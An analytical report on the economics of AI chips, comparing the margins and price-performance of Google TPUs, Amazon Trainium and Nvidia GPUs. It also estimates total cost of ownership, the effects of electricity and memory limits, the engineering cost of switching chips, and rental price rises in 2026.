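Google also pays a markup on its in-house chips. It designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, and Broadcom turns that into a physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood, costs $1,600 to $1,900 to produce and that Google pays about $4,100 for it. By this estimate, Broadcom's gross profit is more than $2,300 per chip, the largest part of the price. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%.

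Amazon does more of the work itself, having bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs. SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip in 2025, costs the company about $4,000. Amazon also uses outside design companies, but they reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs.

### Who builds their own chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, the five large American companies with their own AI chips, are less independent than the term "in-house" suggests. Philpot and San Miguel report in *The AI ASIC Market, Part 2* that Broadcom designs the TPU with Google and OpenAI's chip with OpenAI, and that its competitor Marvell works with Amazon on Trainium and with Microsoft on Maia. Meta also works with Broadcom. According to Hashrate Index, Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Broadcom and Marvell are involved in more than 80% of the big cloud companies'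 custom AI chips.

Google's programme is the oldest and largest. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of Google's 2025 spending on the TPU v6e by the price per chip gives about 2.2 million chips. Amazon had installed more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February 2026, equal in computing power to roughly 930,000 H100s. About a million of the Trainium2 chips were at two campuses that serve Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

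These counts are less reliable than those for Nvidia. Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the number Amazon later disclosed.

Much less is known about the other three programmes. Epoch AI's sales data do not cover Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA chips. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, which gives a rough idea of the scale of its chip programme that year. OpenAI's Jalapeño had not reached volume production when Philpot and San Miguel surveyed the five programmes.

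Broadcom's revenue is a better guide to growth since then. It sold about $20 billion of AI chips and networking parts in 2025. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner* reports that the company expects $58 billion in 2026, and expects that figure to roughly double in 2027 and again in 2028. Nvidia is still far larger, with $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in a single quarter, up 110% from a year earlier. But Broadcom's forecast implies faster growth, of 190% in 2026.

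Analysts at the research firm Omdia expect custom chips to outsell GPUs in units as soon as 2028. But unit counts exaggerate custom chips' share of computing power, because many of them are small. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 2.2 million TPUs in 2024, with the combined speed of only 730,000 H100s. Nvidia sold 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year.

### What outsiders pay for TPUs

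For years, companies other than Google could use TPUs only by renting them from Google's cloud business. That changed with an agreement to supply Anthropic with a million Ironwood TPUs. According to Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* (2025), a translation of a SemiAnalysis report, Anthropic buys 400,000 of the chips directly from Broadcom, in finished racks, for about $10 billion. It rents the other 600,000 from Google under contracts that SemiAnalysis values at $42 billion.

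The purchase works out at $25,000 per chip, about twice the $12,000 that Epoch AI estimates Google pays for an Ironwood. The difference is not all profit, because a finished rack also contains networking and other equipment that the estimate leaves out. The rental comes to $70,000 per chip, but that also pays for electricity and buildings.

Costs per hour allow a more direct comparison. At one setting in their September 2026 tests, Ibarra and colleagues calculated that Ironwood produces 77% more text per dollar than Nvidia's B200 at Google's own cost, and 50% more at an outside buyer's cost. The chips and their output are the same in both calculations, so the outside buyer's cost must be about 17% higher, or about $1.21 per chip-hour compared with Google's $1.03. SemiAnalysis' 2025 figures imply a larger gap of about 25% for Anthropic's rented chips. The markup on the hardware alone must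 be higher than either figure, because the hourly cost also includes expenses such as electricity, on which Google's chip business earns nothing.

TPU sales have become a substantial business since then. According to Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, called the contribution of TPU sales to cloud revenue in the September 2026 quarter "meaningful", but did not disclose the revenue or the margin. One investor told Reuters there was no reason to expect a margin much different from Nvidia's. If that is right, outside buyers will get little of Google's saving.

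Anthropic's stock-market filing shows how large such purchases have become. The company has signed five-year equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion, according to The Daily Upside. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised at least $276 billion to three cloud companies: about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Cloud contracts bundle chips with buildings, power and other services, so these totals are a poor guide to the price of a TPU.

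### Taking the margin out of the comparison

Epoch AI rates chips by bit-operations per second per dollar, with an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 scoring 1. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e scored 5.88, Trainium2 4.38 and Nvidia's GB300 2.33. The v6e has only 93% of the H100's speed, but it scores higher because it costs Google $4,100.

Epoch AI counts the TPU and Trainium at procurement cost and the GB300 at its sale price. The scores are therefore a fair guide to what each owner gets for its money, but they mix differences in technology with differences in markup. Epoch AI warns that its method makes the TPU and Trainium look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

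To correct for this, suppose that Nvidia's gross margin on the GB300 is 75%. Production then accounts for a quarter of the price, and valuing the chip at production cost raises its score to

2.33 ÷ (1 − 0.75) ≈ 9.3

This puts the GB300 well ahead of both in-house chips, but the v6e's price includes Broadcom's margin, which a fair comparison also has to remove. At a production cost of $1,750, the v6e scores 5.88 × 4,100 ÷ 1,750, or about 13.8. It then scores 1.5 times as high as the GB300, compared with 2.5 times at the prices owners pay.

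Company-wide margins may also understate Nvidia's markup on the chip itself. Adjusting Epoch AI's estimate for the B200 to account for the GB300's larger memory and costlier packaging gives a production cost of roughly $8,700. At a price of about $43,000, the margin is 80%, and the GB300's score rises to 11.7.

The v6e is also an older and simpler chip, and Ironwood is closer in age to the GB300. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates Ironwood at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so it scores about 5.0 at $12,000 and 11.8 at its production cost of roughly $5,050.

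| Chip | Score at the owner's price | Score at production cost |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | 13.8 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | slightly above 4.38 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 9.3 to 11.7 |
| GB300 at 8 or 16 bits | 1.55 | 6.2 to 7.8 |

Amazon's advantage from using its own chip comes entirely from avoiding Nvidia's margin. Trainium2 gives Amazon 1.9 times as much speed per dollar as a GB300 bought at Nvidia's price, but if both chips were priced at production cost, the GB300 would give at least twice as much speed per dollar as Trainium2.

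How much of Google's advantage comes from lower markups depends on the number format. If the comparison counts the GB300's extra 4-bit hardware, Ironwood offers 1 to 1.3 times the GB300's value at production cost, so avoiding the seller's margin explains most or all of a twofold advantage. At 8 bits, which both chips support, Ironwood offers 1.5 to 1.9 times the value at production cost, so Google's design is itself better value, and lower markups roughly double the advantage.

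All of these production-cost scores leave out research and design. To cover its production costs and operating expenses without making a profit, Nvidia would have to charge about 33% of its current prices, which would give the GB300 a score of 7.0. For Google, spreading the $500 million design cost assumed earlier over 2.2 million v6e chips adds only about $230 per chip, or 6% of what Google pays for each.

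The scores also favour chips with little memory, because they count only peak arithmetic speed. Ironwood is newer and faster than the v6e but scores lower, partly because Google built it for training and gave it more memory. The H100 in the denominator stays at its sale price throughout, which affects every score by the same factor.

### Why a lower margin helps only once

If competition forced a seller to cut its gross margin from 75% to 50% while its costs stayed the same, the price would fall by half. This would double price-performance, which takes about two years at the 41% annual growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Price-performance would then grow at the same rate as before.

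If the cut were spread over five years, measured price-performance would grow by 62% a year instead of 41%. A forecaster who extended this faster trend for another five years would overestimate price-performance by a factor of two, because the seller could not repeat the cut. Even selling at production cost would bring only a fourfold gain. A company also has to pay for research, so a more realistic limit is about threefold, equal to a little over three years of progress.

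A move from Nvidia's chips to in-house ones has a similar effect on Epoch AI's sales-weighted average. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of the computing power bought. If chips with their average score took half of all spending, and the rest of the mix stayed the same, the overall average would rise by about 59%. If the in-house share then stayed at half, the shift would not raise the average any further.

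Outside sales of TPUs will lower their measured price-performance, and therefore the average across AI chips, even if the TPUs themselves don't change. Epoch AI's 2025 figures value every TPU at what Google pays, but once outsiders buy them, Epoch plans to use the average price across all customers, which will be higher.

Spending can also affect price through margins. A larger market makes it worthwhile for more companies to pay the fixed cost of developing a rival chip, and more rivals could force prices down. If a tenfold increase in spending cut the margin from 75% to 50%, the spending elasticity η would be about −0.3 over that range. This effect would disappear once the margin reached the lowest level sellers could bear.

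So far, Nvidia's accounts show no sign that in-house chips are reducing its margin. Its revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, while its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8%. That means its prices rose by about 6% relative to its production costs.

### Has competition lowered Nvidia's prices?

A buyer with a credible alternative can demand better terms from Nvidia without using the alternative. SemiAnalysis' report, as translated by Wallstreetcn, estimates that OpenAI saved about 30% on the total cost of its Nvidia computing clusters because it could have turned to TPUs, although it had not yet deployed any.

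SemiAnalysis believes that Nvidia prefers investing in its customers to cutting prices openly, because open cuts would lower its gross margin and alarm shareholders. A customer that spends Nvidia's investment on GPUs pays less in effect, but the official price stays the same. OpenAI's 30% saving therefore depends on how much of such an investment one counts as a discount. Nvidia also gets shares in return, and if they are worth what it paid for them, there is no discount.

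These benefits went to a few companies. Nvidia said it invested $3.7 billion in private companies in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, or 7% of its revenue. Even if all that money were a hidden rebate, the average price of Nvidia's products would have been only 7% lower.

Chip sellers can also compete without cutting prices by offering financial guarantees. A guarantee lets a customer borrow more cheaply, which lowers the cost of computation but not the price of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Banks are to finance the purchase of $63 billion worth of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic to lease, and Broadcom has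 agreed to cover part of any loss if Anthropic fails to pay. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion and cites the analyst Gil Luria, who considers such arrangements necessary to compete with Nvidia.

There is also some evidence of ordinary price cuts. In September 2024 the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying Nvidia had recently cut the H100's price to between $20,000 and $23,000. But the 2023 shortage had eased by then and Blackwell was about to arrive, so Nvidia had reasons to cut the price of an ageing chip even without pressure from TPUs.

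Nvidia's plans for 2027 suggest it still has considerable power over prices. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January, because it is honouring agreed prices while its costs rise. It then plans to revise its prices and restore the margin to 72–73%. If costs stayed at their new level, raising the margin from 71.5% to 72.5% would require a price rise of about 4%. On the November 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, avoided answering directly.

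The evidence is therefore strongest that Nvidia gives special terms to the largest laboratories, and weak that prices have fallen across the market. Shortages may be hiding some of the effect of competition. Nvidia says that demand still exceeds supply, and a seller that can't fill its orders has little reason to cut prices, however good the alternatives are.

### What the premium pays for

Buyers may be willing to pay more for Nvidia's chips because they come with mature software and can run almost any model. The company's high margin therefore does not necessarily mean that buyers lack a choice.

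Tests on real models support part of this argument. On Epoch AI's scale, Ironwood at Google's price gives 2.8 times as much peak speed per dollar as the GB200, which contains a slightly faster version of the B200. But when Ibarra and colleagues measured the cost of producing text for an outside buyer, Ironwood's advantage over the B200 was much smaller. At 100 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300, so Ironwood produced 23% more text per dollar than the B200. The advantage reached 50% at 20 tokens a second, but at some other settings the B200 was cheaper. Outside buyers pay Google's markup, and they also pay for servers and electricity whichever chip they choose.

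Nvidia did better when its software could use the full hardware. Disaggregated serving uses separate groups of chips to read a user's prompt and to write the answer. Google has used this technique internally for years but had not finished a version for outside customers by September 2026. A rack of Nvidia GB300s using it gave about 30% more performance per dollar than Google's Ironwood without it, at medium response times. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to close that gap within months.

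Software for a less common chip also takes work. Preparing the first model for Google's new software for outside customers took hundreds of hours of engineering. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on chips can easily afford this, but a company with a few hundred chips may save less on hardware than it spends on engineers. This helps to explain why Anthropic became the largest outside customer for TPUs while smaller buyers have mostly stayed with Nvidia. Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, also cites software to justify Google's prices. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes him as saying that customers get "much more than just a chip", because the system includes software as well as hardware.

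A chip's flexibility matters most when its buyer's plans change. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier than Nvidia's GPUs for a lender who may have to lease the chips to someone else, because fewer companies can use TPUs. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and its owner can sell it for $12,000 after three years, while a specialised chip of the same speed costs $20,000 and has no resale value. After resale, the GPU has cost its owner $18,000, which is $2,000 less than the specialised chip, although its purchase price was 50% higher.

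## From the price of a chip to the cost of useful work

To use an accelerator, its owner must put it in a server, connect the server to others and house them in a building with power and cooling. This can bring the total to roughly twice the price of the chip. The owner also pays for every hour of the chip's life, including hours when it is waiting for data or idle after a failure. Analysts call the sum the total cost of ownership, and it can fall much more slowly than chip prices.

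### An hourly cost for one H100

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates that a large cloud company pays about $190,000 for a server with eight H100s. Networking, storage and other items bring the total to $250,000, or $31,250 per chip.

Installing a chip in a data centre adds to its cost. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $14 billion, or $14,000 per kilowatt, for things other than computing hardware. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, according to the computing provider Lyceum. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, slightly below that maximum, each H100's share of these other costs is about $16,800, which brings the cost of the installed chip to about $48,000.

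For electricity, Epoch AI uses an average US price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. It multiplies the computers' consumption by 1.14 to cover cooling and losses in power conversion, and assumes that a data centre draws 71% of its capacity on average. For one H100 over four years:

- Hardware and building: $48,000 ÷ (4 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.37 an hour
- Electricity: 1.2 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $0.11 an hour at full draw, or $0.08 at 71%; say $0.10
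- Total: about $1.47 an hour

This is close to the $1.42 that Patel and Nishball use for an owner's cost in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives a lower July 2026 estimate of $1.17.

Two simplifications in the example partly cancel out. It leaves out interest, and it writes off the building over four years, although *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum post, gives such buildings a useful life of 10 to 15 years. Epoch AI's annual charge, which includes the cost of capital, is 24% of the purchase price for servers and 13% for buildings. At those rates the H100 costs $1.11 an hour, or $1.21 with electricity.

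The hardware price is less certain than the electricity cost. Patel and Nishball's server works out at $23,750 per chip, less than the $26,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the H100 alone in 2025. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found, using prices for older Nvidia hardware, that a complete server costs 1.64 times as much as its chips, and added 23% for the network between servers. At those ratios, a $26,000 chip becomes $52,000 of equipment, excluding the building. The ratios come from Nvidia's own branded servers, so the $48,000 is probably closer to what the largest buyers pay and too low for everyone else.

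The yearly cost of a data centre depends more on how long its computers last than on the price of electricity. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre full of GB200s, the yearly cost is $8.5 billion. It rises to about $13 billion if the computers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Doubling the electricity price would add only about $0.6 billion.

How long a chip is worth keeping depends on how fast new chips improve. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year, because price-performance grew by 38% a year in the data they used. At 49% annual growth, the same reasoning gives a loss of 33%. Fast progress therefore raises the cost of owning a chip today, even though it makes future computation cheaper.

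### Electricity and the limits of cheaper hardware

Electricity makes up about 7% of the hourly cost in the H100 example. Epoch AI's inputs for the one-gigawatt data centre imply almost the same share, about $590 million out of $8.5 billion. Other assumptions can double that share. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, a manufacturer of AI servers, expects a yearly power bill of $1.3 billion per gigawatt and depreciation six times as large. Power would then be 14% of the two combined. But that bill implies a price of nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if the site runs at full power all year.

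Now suppose that everything except electricity becomes ten times cheaper, while the chip's speed and power stay the same.

| Cost per hour | Today | Hardware 10× cheaper | Hardware free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and building | $1.37 | $0.14 | $0 |
| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | $1.47 | $0.24 | $0.10 |
| Electricity's share | 7% | 42% | 100% |

A tenfold fall in hardware prices makes an hour of computation only about six times cheaper, and even free hardware would make it only 15 times cheaper.

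This calculation overstates the saving, because it makes the building ten times cheaper as well. A data centre's transformers and cooling systems have to match the power its computers draw, whatever the computers cost. With Epoch AI's yearly rates, the H100's server and network cost $0.86 an hour, its share of the building $0.25 and its electricity $0.10. If only the server and network become ten times cheaper, the total falls from $1.21 to about $0.43, a factor of 2.8. Going much lower requires chips that do more work per watt, because they need less electricity and less of the building for each operation.

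*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the performance per watt of leading systems grew 34% a year from 2019 to 2025 (90% interval: 25% to 43%). Nearly all of the gain came from more efficient chips. Better cooling and power delivery can't add much now, since eliminating their 14% overhead would save only 12% of the electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues report a faster rate, 55% a year, for the 16-bit speed per watt of Nvidia's best GPU in each year since 2007. Their period includes a one-off jump from the arrival of tensor cores in 2017, before the supercomputer data begin.

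If these trends continue, electricity will remain a modest share of the cost. In the supercomputer data, speed per dollar grew about as fast as speed per watt, which would keep electricity's share constant. Even if speed per dollar grew by 49% a year and speed per watt by 34%, electricity's share would rise only from 7% to about 17% in ten years.

Energy is a much tighter limit on price cuts that come without any gain in efficiency, such as a fall in Nvidia's profit margin. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* estimates that a gigawatt data centre contains about $20 billion of Nvidia servers. At a 70% margin, $14 billion of that is Nvidia's gross profit, or $2.8 billion a year over five years. The data centre costs $9 billion to $11 billion a year to own and run, so removing the margin would cut the price of the servers by 70% but the annual cost of the data centre by only 25% to 30%.

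The post concludes that computation without Nvidia might cost at most about 25% less, all else equal. But a rival chip can also do more work per watt. A reply in the same discussion estimates that a gigawatt of Google's Ironwood TPUs has about twice the 8-bit speed of a gigawatt of GB200s. If so, the saving per operation could be much larger than 25%.

The same dilution applies to η, the spending elasticity of price. If chips make up half of the total cost and their η is −0.2, the η of computation as a whole is only about −0.1, unless spending also affects the price of buildings and power.

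Developers pay for research staff and energy as well as hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which were released between 2020 and 2023. Hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff share is probably lower now, because the leading developers' spending on chips has grown so much since then.

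### What software and failures do to the cost

The earlier estimate of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar included only the price of the H100 itself. At $1.47 an hour and the same 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 9.7 × 10^17 FLOP, a little over half as much.

Better software can raise that figure on the same hardware. Patel and Nishball report tests in which 128 H100s trained a model of GPT-3's size with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilisation at 16-bit precision rose from 34% to 54%, and training became about 57% faster, a larger gain than hardware price-performance makes in a typical year. At 8-bit precision, utilisation rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, and the cost of training on a million tokens fell from 72 to 54 cents.

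Such gains run out, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and the easy improvements come early. A much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024. If the cost of training falls quickly in a chip's first two years, forecasters should therefore expect it to fall more slowly later.

The H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but in the same tests the chip reached a smaller share of its peak at 8 bits. With the December software, switching from 16 to 8 bits made training only about 1.46 times as fast. A price-performance trend that counts each halving of the number format as a doubling of speed would have overstated the gain.

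Failures also reduce the amount of useful work a cluster does per dollar. In a large training run, one broken chip or cable can stop thousands of chips until engineers restart the job from its last saved state. In one SemiAnalysis scenario, a cluster is interrupted every 4.8 hours and loses 13.5% of its useful work to downtime and idle spare machines. In another, with interruptions every 2.9 hours and slower recovery, it loses 28%. These losses would reduce the H100's 9.7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar to 8.4 × 10^17 and 7.0 × 10^17 respectively, if the utilisation figure does not already include the stoppages.

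New chips tend to fail more often. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball knew of no large training run completed on the GB200, whose connections between chips kept failing. Buyers were already spending heavily on the GB200, so it raised the average price-performance of chips sold before it could reliably do the most demanding work.

### When memory is the limit

FLOP per dollar is a reasonable guide to the cost of training, but it can be badly wrong for the cost of running a finished language model, because memory speed is usually the limit when a model generates one token at a time.

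Consider a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each on a single H100. To produce one token, the chip has to read all 70 billion bytes, and its memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second:

- Reading the weights: 70 × 10^9 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 21 milliseconds
- Arithmetic, at two operations per weight: 140 × 10^9 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

The chip can write about 48 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the time.

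The owner can spread the cost by serving many users at once, because each reading of the weights then produces one token for every user. In this example, arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when there are about 300 simultaneous users. But the chip must also store and read a separate record of each user's earlier text, called the KV cache, so it may run out of memory before it can serve that many. Larger groups also slow down each user's answer.

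Memory size and speed double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and they grow even more slowly per dollar because GPU prices have risen. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory speed per dollar grew 7.8% a year and memory size per dollar 9.0%, compared with 40.8% for 16-bit arithmetic. At those rates, memory speed per dollar would grow 2.1-fold in ten years, and arithmetic per dollar 31-fold.

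Measurements show that running language models has become much cheaper, by more than the gain in arithmetic per dollar. SemiAnalysis compares the cost of running the DeepSeek R1 model on H100s and on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GB200s. An hour on a GB200 costs its owner 1.6 times as much as an hour on an H100, and the GB200's peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times as high, so it offers about 1.6 times the arithmetic per dollar. The comparison covers three speeds of text generation, with both systems running at the same speed each time. At the slowest, a million tokens cost $0.082 on the GB200 and $0.59 on the H100, a factor of seven. At the fastest, they cost $0.11 and $2.18, a factor of 20.

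Much of this gap probably comes from how each system shares its memory. DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion weights, which take up 670 gigabytes at 8 bits. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over several servers with slower links between them. A GB200 rack has about 14,000 gigabytes behind fast links, which leaves plenty of room for the KV caches of many users. The GB200 can also use 4-bit numbers, which halves the data it has to read for each weight, but 4-bit arithmetic would only double its advantage on paper to about 3.2.

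Software can also generate more tokens each time the chip reads the model's weights. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, discarding wrong guesses. The checking uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, and the final text is as good as if the large model had generated it alone.

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early samples of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin system run DeepSeek R1 with five times the performance per dollar of the GB200 and 5.4 times the performance per megawatt. A forecaster using arithmetic or memory speed per dollar would not have predicted gains this large. They came from changing several parts of the system together, and there is no long record of such gains to extrapolate.

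### TPUs and GPUs on the same model

By Epoch AI's figures, Ironwood gives Google 2.8 times as much peak speed per dollar of chip price as a GB200. Much of that advantage disappears when the comparison includes the rest of the system. Ibarra and colleagues put Google's cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, while SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.86 for a GB200. At 8 bits, Ironwood peaks at 4,600 trillion operations per second and the GB200 at 5,000 trillion, so Google gets about 1.7 times as much peak speed per dollar from Ironwood. An outside buyer, who pays about $1.21 an hour, gets 1.4 times as much.

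The measured results come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of chips running language models. The tests compared Ironwood with the B200 and B300, GPUs that each peak at roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The table shows Ironwood's output per dollar relative to each GPU, based on an outside buyer's costs.

| Comparison | Relative to B200 | Relative to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 1.46× | 1.91× |
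| Text at 20 tokens a second per user | 1.50× | 1.96× |
| Text at 100 tokens a second per user | 1.23× | 1.52× |
| Median response time of 20 seconds | 1.08× | 1.35× |

Ironwood keeps all of its on-paper cost advantage over the B200 when the chips serve many users slowly. It keeps about half at 100 tokens a second, and less when the target is a complete answer within 20 seconds. At a median response time of about 30 seconds, the B200 is cheaper.

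Ironwood's best result also involved a longer wait for users, which the price per token doesn't reflect. With 256 requests in progress at once, they waited 5.4 seconds on average for the first token, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. That delay would matter to a chatbot's users but not to a company that processes documents overnight.

The B300 column makes Ironwood look better than it should, because the B300's price includes extra 4-bit hardware that an 8-bit test does not use. The B200 is therefore the fairer comparison.

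These results are for a single model, Qwen3.5, which Google chose as the first to run on its new software. Google's engineers tuned that software partly for the benchmark's settings. The test inputs were random and shared no text, whereas real users often send the same long instructions repeatedly, and a system can save work by storing them. InferenceX also tests only the running of finished models, while Anthropic, the largest outside customer for TPUs, uses them mainly for training. The advantage of 8% to 50% over the B200 is the best public evidence on the subject, but it could change considerably with another model.

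### What it costs to move

Most developers write their models with PyTorch, a software library that works best on Nvidia's chips. To run such a model on a TPU, users outside Google have had to use software that translates it into JAX, Google's library. Ibarra and colleagues report that this translation caused many problems. Google's replacement, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch use a TPU directly. It was in private testing in early September 2026, with a public release planned for October.

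TorchTPU removes the translation step, but engineers still have to tune models for the chip. The most demanding steps of a model run on kernels, small programs that engineers write for a particular type of chip. One difficulty on Ironwood is filling its systolic array, which has 256 rows and 256 columns. In Llama 3 8B, the tables of numbers in the attention step are only 128 wide, so half of the array multiplies by zeros and utilisation in that step can't exceed 50%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses a width of 64, which lowers the limit to 25%. A GPU multiplies smaller tables at a time, so it loses almost no utilisation at these widths.

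Tuning can bring quick gains. In one case, padding filled half of the memory set aside for the KV cache. A new layout doubled the usable space and raised output by 16.5% with 128 requests in progress. But engineers have to start again when a model has an unusual shape. Ibarra and colleagues expect the work to take weeks for a model that suits the TPU. For other models, they expect engineers to need new kernels before the TPU can match a GPU.

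Switching to Ironwood saves money only if a company replaces enough GPUs to cover the engineering work. At 100 tokens a second, Ironwood does the work of a B200 for 18% less. A B200 costs $1.73 an hour, so as a rough estimate, replacing one saves $2,800 a year. Cottier and colleagues estimate the median yearly cost of an AI researcher or engineer at $330,000, or about $165 an hour. If moving one model takes 500 hours, it costs roughly $80,000, which a company would recover in a year by replacing 30 GPUs. A permanent team of ten engineers costs $3.3 million a year, so the company would have to replace about 1,200 GPUs to cover it. That threshold will fall if Google's public software improves enough that customers no longer need such a team.

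## What a surge in spending does to prices within a few years

A sudden rise in spending makes computation more expensive for a year or more, because buyers can place orders much faster than suppliers can add factories, memory lines and power connections. The hourly rent of an H100 rose by about half between January and August 2026, although the chip was four years old and better ones were on sale. The spending elasticity of price, η, is above zero over this horizon, but its size is hard to tell, partly because rents and purchase prices move very differently.

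### Why supply responds slowly

A working accelerator needs silicon, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and a powered place in a data centre. The scarcest of these limits how many accelerators can be supplied. Suppose there is enough of each for one million accelerators a year, and demand jumps to 1.5 million. Within a year, suppliers expand silicon and packaging by 50%, power by 30% and memory by 20%. Memory then limits output to 1.2 million. Buyers bid up its price until demand falls to that level, and some of the new silicon and packaging capacity stays idle.

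A new chip plant takes about two years to build, and its owner first has to believe that the demand will last. Memory production is no quicker to expand, and the research firm TrendForce expects supplies to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express. In China, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a market report from September 2026, identifies power as a key constraint, because builders can't speed up grid work to match the growth of computing capacity. A cabinet of servers there also now draws 20 kilowatts instead of 7 to 10, so the same connection feeds fewer cabinets.

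Diverting existing production is faster than building new capacity. Memory makers have moved capacity from ordinary memory to the types that AI systems and servers use. This increases the supply of memory for accelerators but leaves less for other buyers.

### Rents and purchase prices

Nvidia now sells very few H100s, so the number available to rent is practically fixed. When more people want them, the rent rises until enough users stop renting. The supply of new chips can grow, though slowly, and their price depends on what buyers expect to earn from them over their whole life.

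Suppose a buyer expects to rent out a chip for $2 an hour over four years. If a shortage raises the rent to $3 for one year only, the buyer's total income rises by 12.5%, which justifies paying 12.5% more for the chip. The buyer would pay 50% more only if the shortage seemed likely to last all four years.

High rents also give companies a strong reason to add capacity. An installed H100 costs about $48,000 by the earlier estimate. At $1.70 an hour, the one-year contract rate of October 2025, renting it out constantly recovers that cost in 39 months, not counting electricity. At $2.95 an hour, it takes 22 months.

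The response of supply determines η. Let ε (epsilon) be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. The quantity is then proportional to P^ε. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to P^(1+ε), which gives

η = 1 ÷ (1 + ε)

| Supply elasticity ε | η | Computation from 10× the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed stock) | 1 | 1× |
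| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2× |
| 4 | 0.2 | 6.3× |
| Very large | 0 | 10× |

When the stock of chips is fixed, a 1% rise in spending raises rents by 1% (η = 1), because the extra money can't buy more chips. A rise in H100 rents is therefore good evidence that demand has grown, but it is of very little use for estimating how many new chips the same spending would produce. For η to be 0.2, suppliers must deliver 4% more chips for each 1% rise in price, which would be hard for factories already running at full capacity.

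### Rents in 2026

Tom's Hardware put the combined 2025 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion. Parameter, a financial news site, reports that they plan to spend about $700 billion in 2026, some 70% more. These sums include buildings and much else besides chips.

GPU rental prices rose along with the spending. The Taiwanese news report *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (聯合新聞網, 2026) cites figures from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that an hour on an H100 cost just under $2 at the start of the year and nearly $3 by August. The hourly price of a B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. At 40% utilisation, a dollar of H100 rental bought about 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP in January and 4.7 × 10^17 in August.

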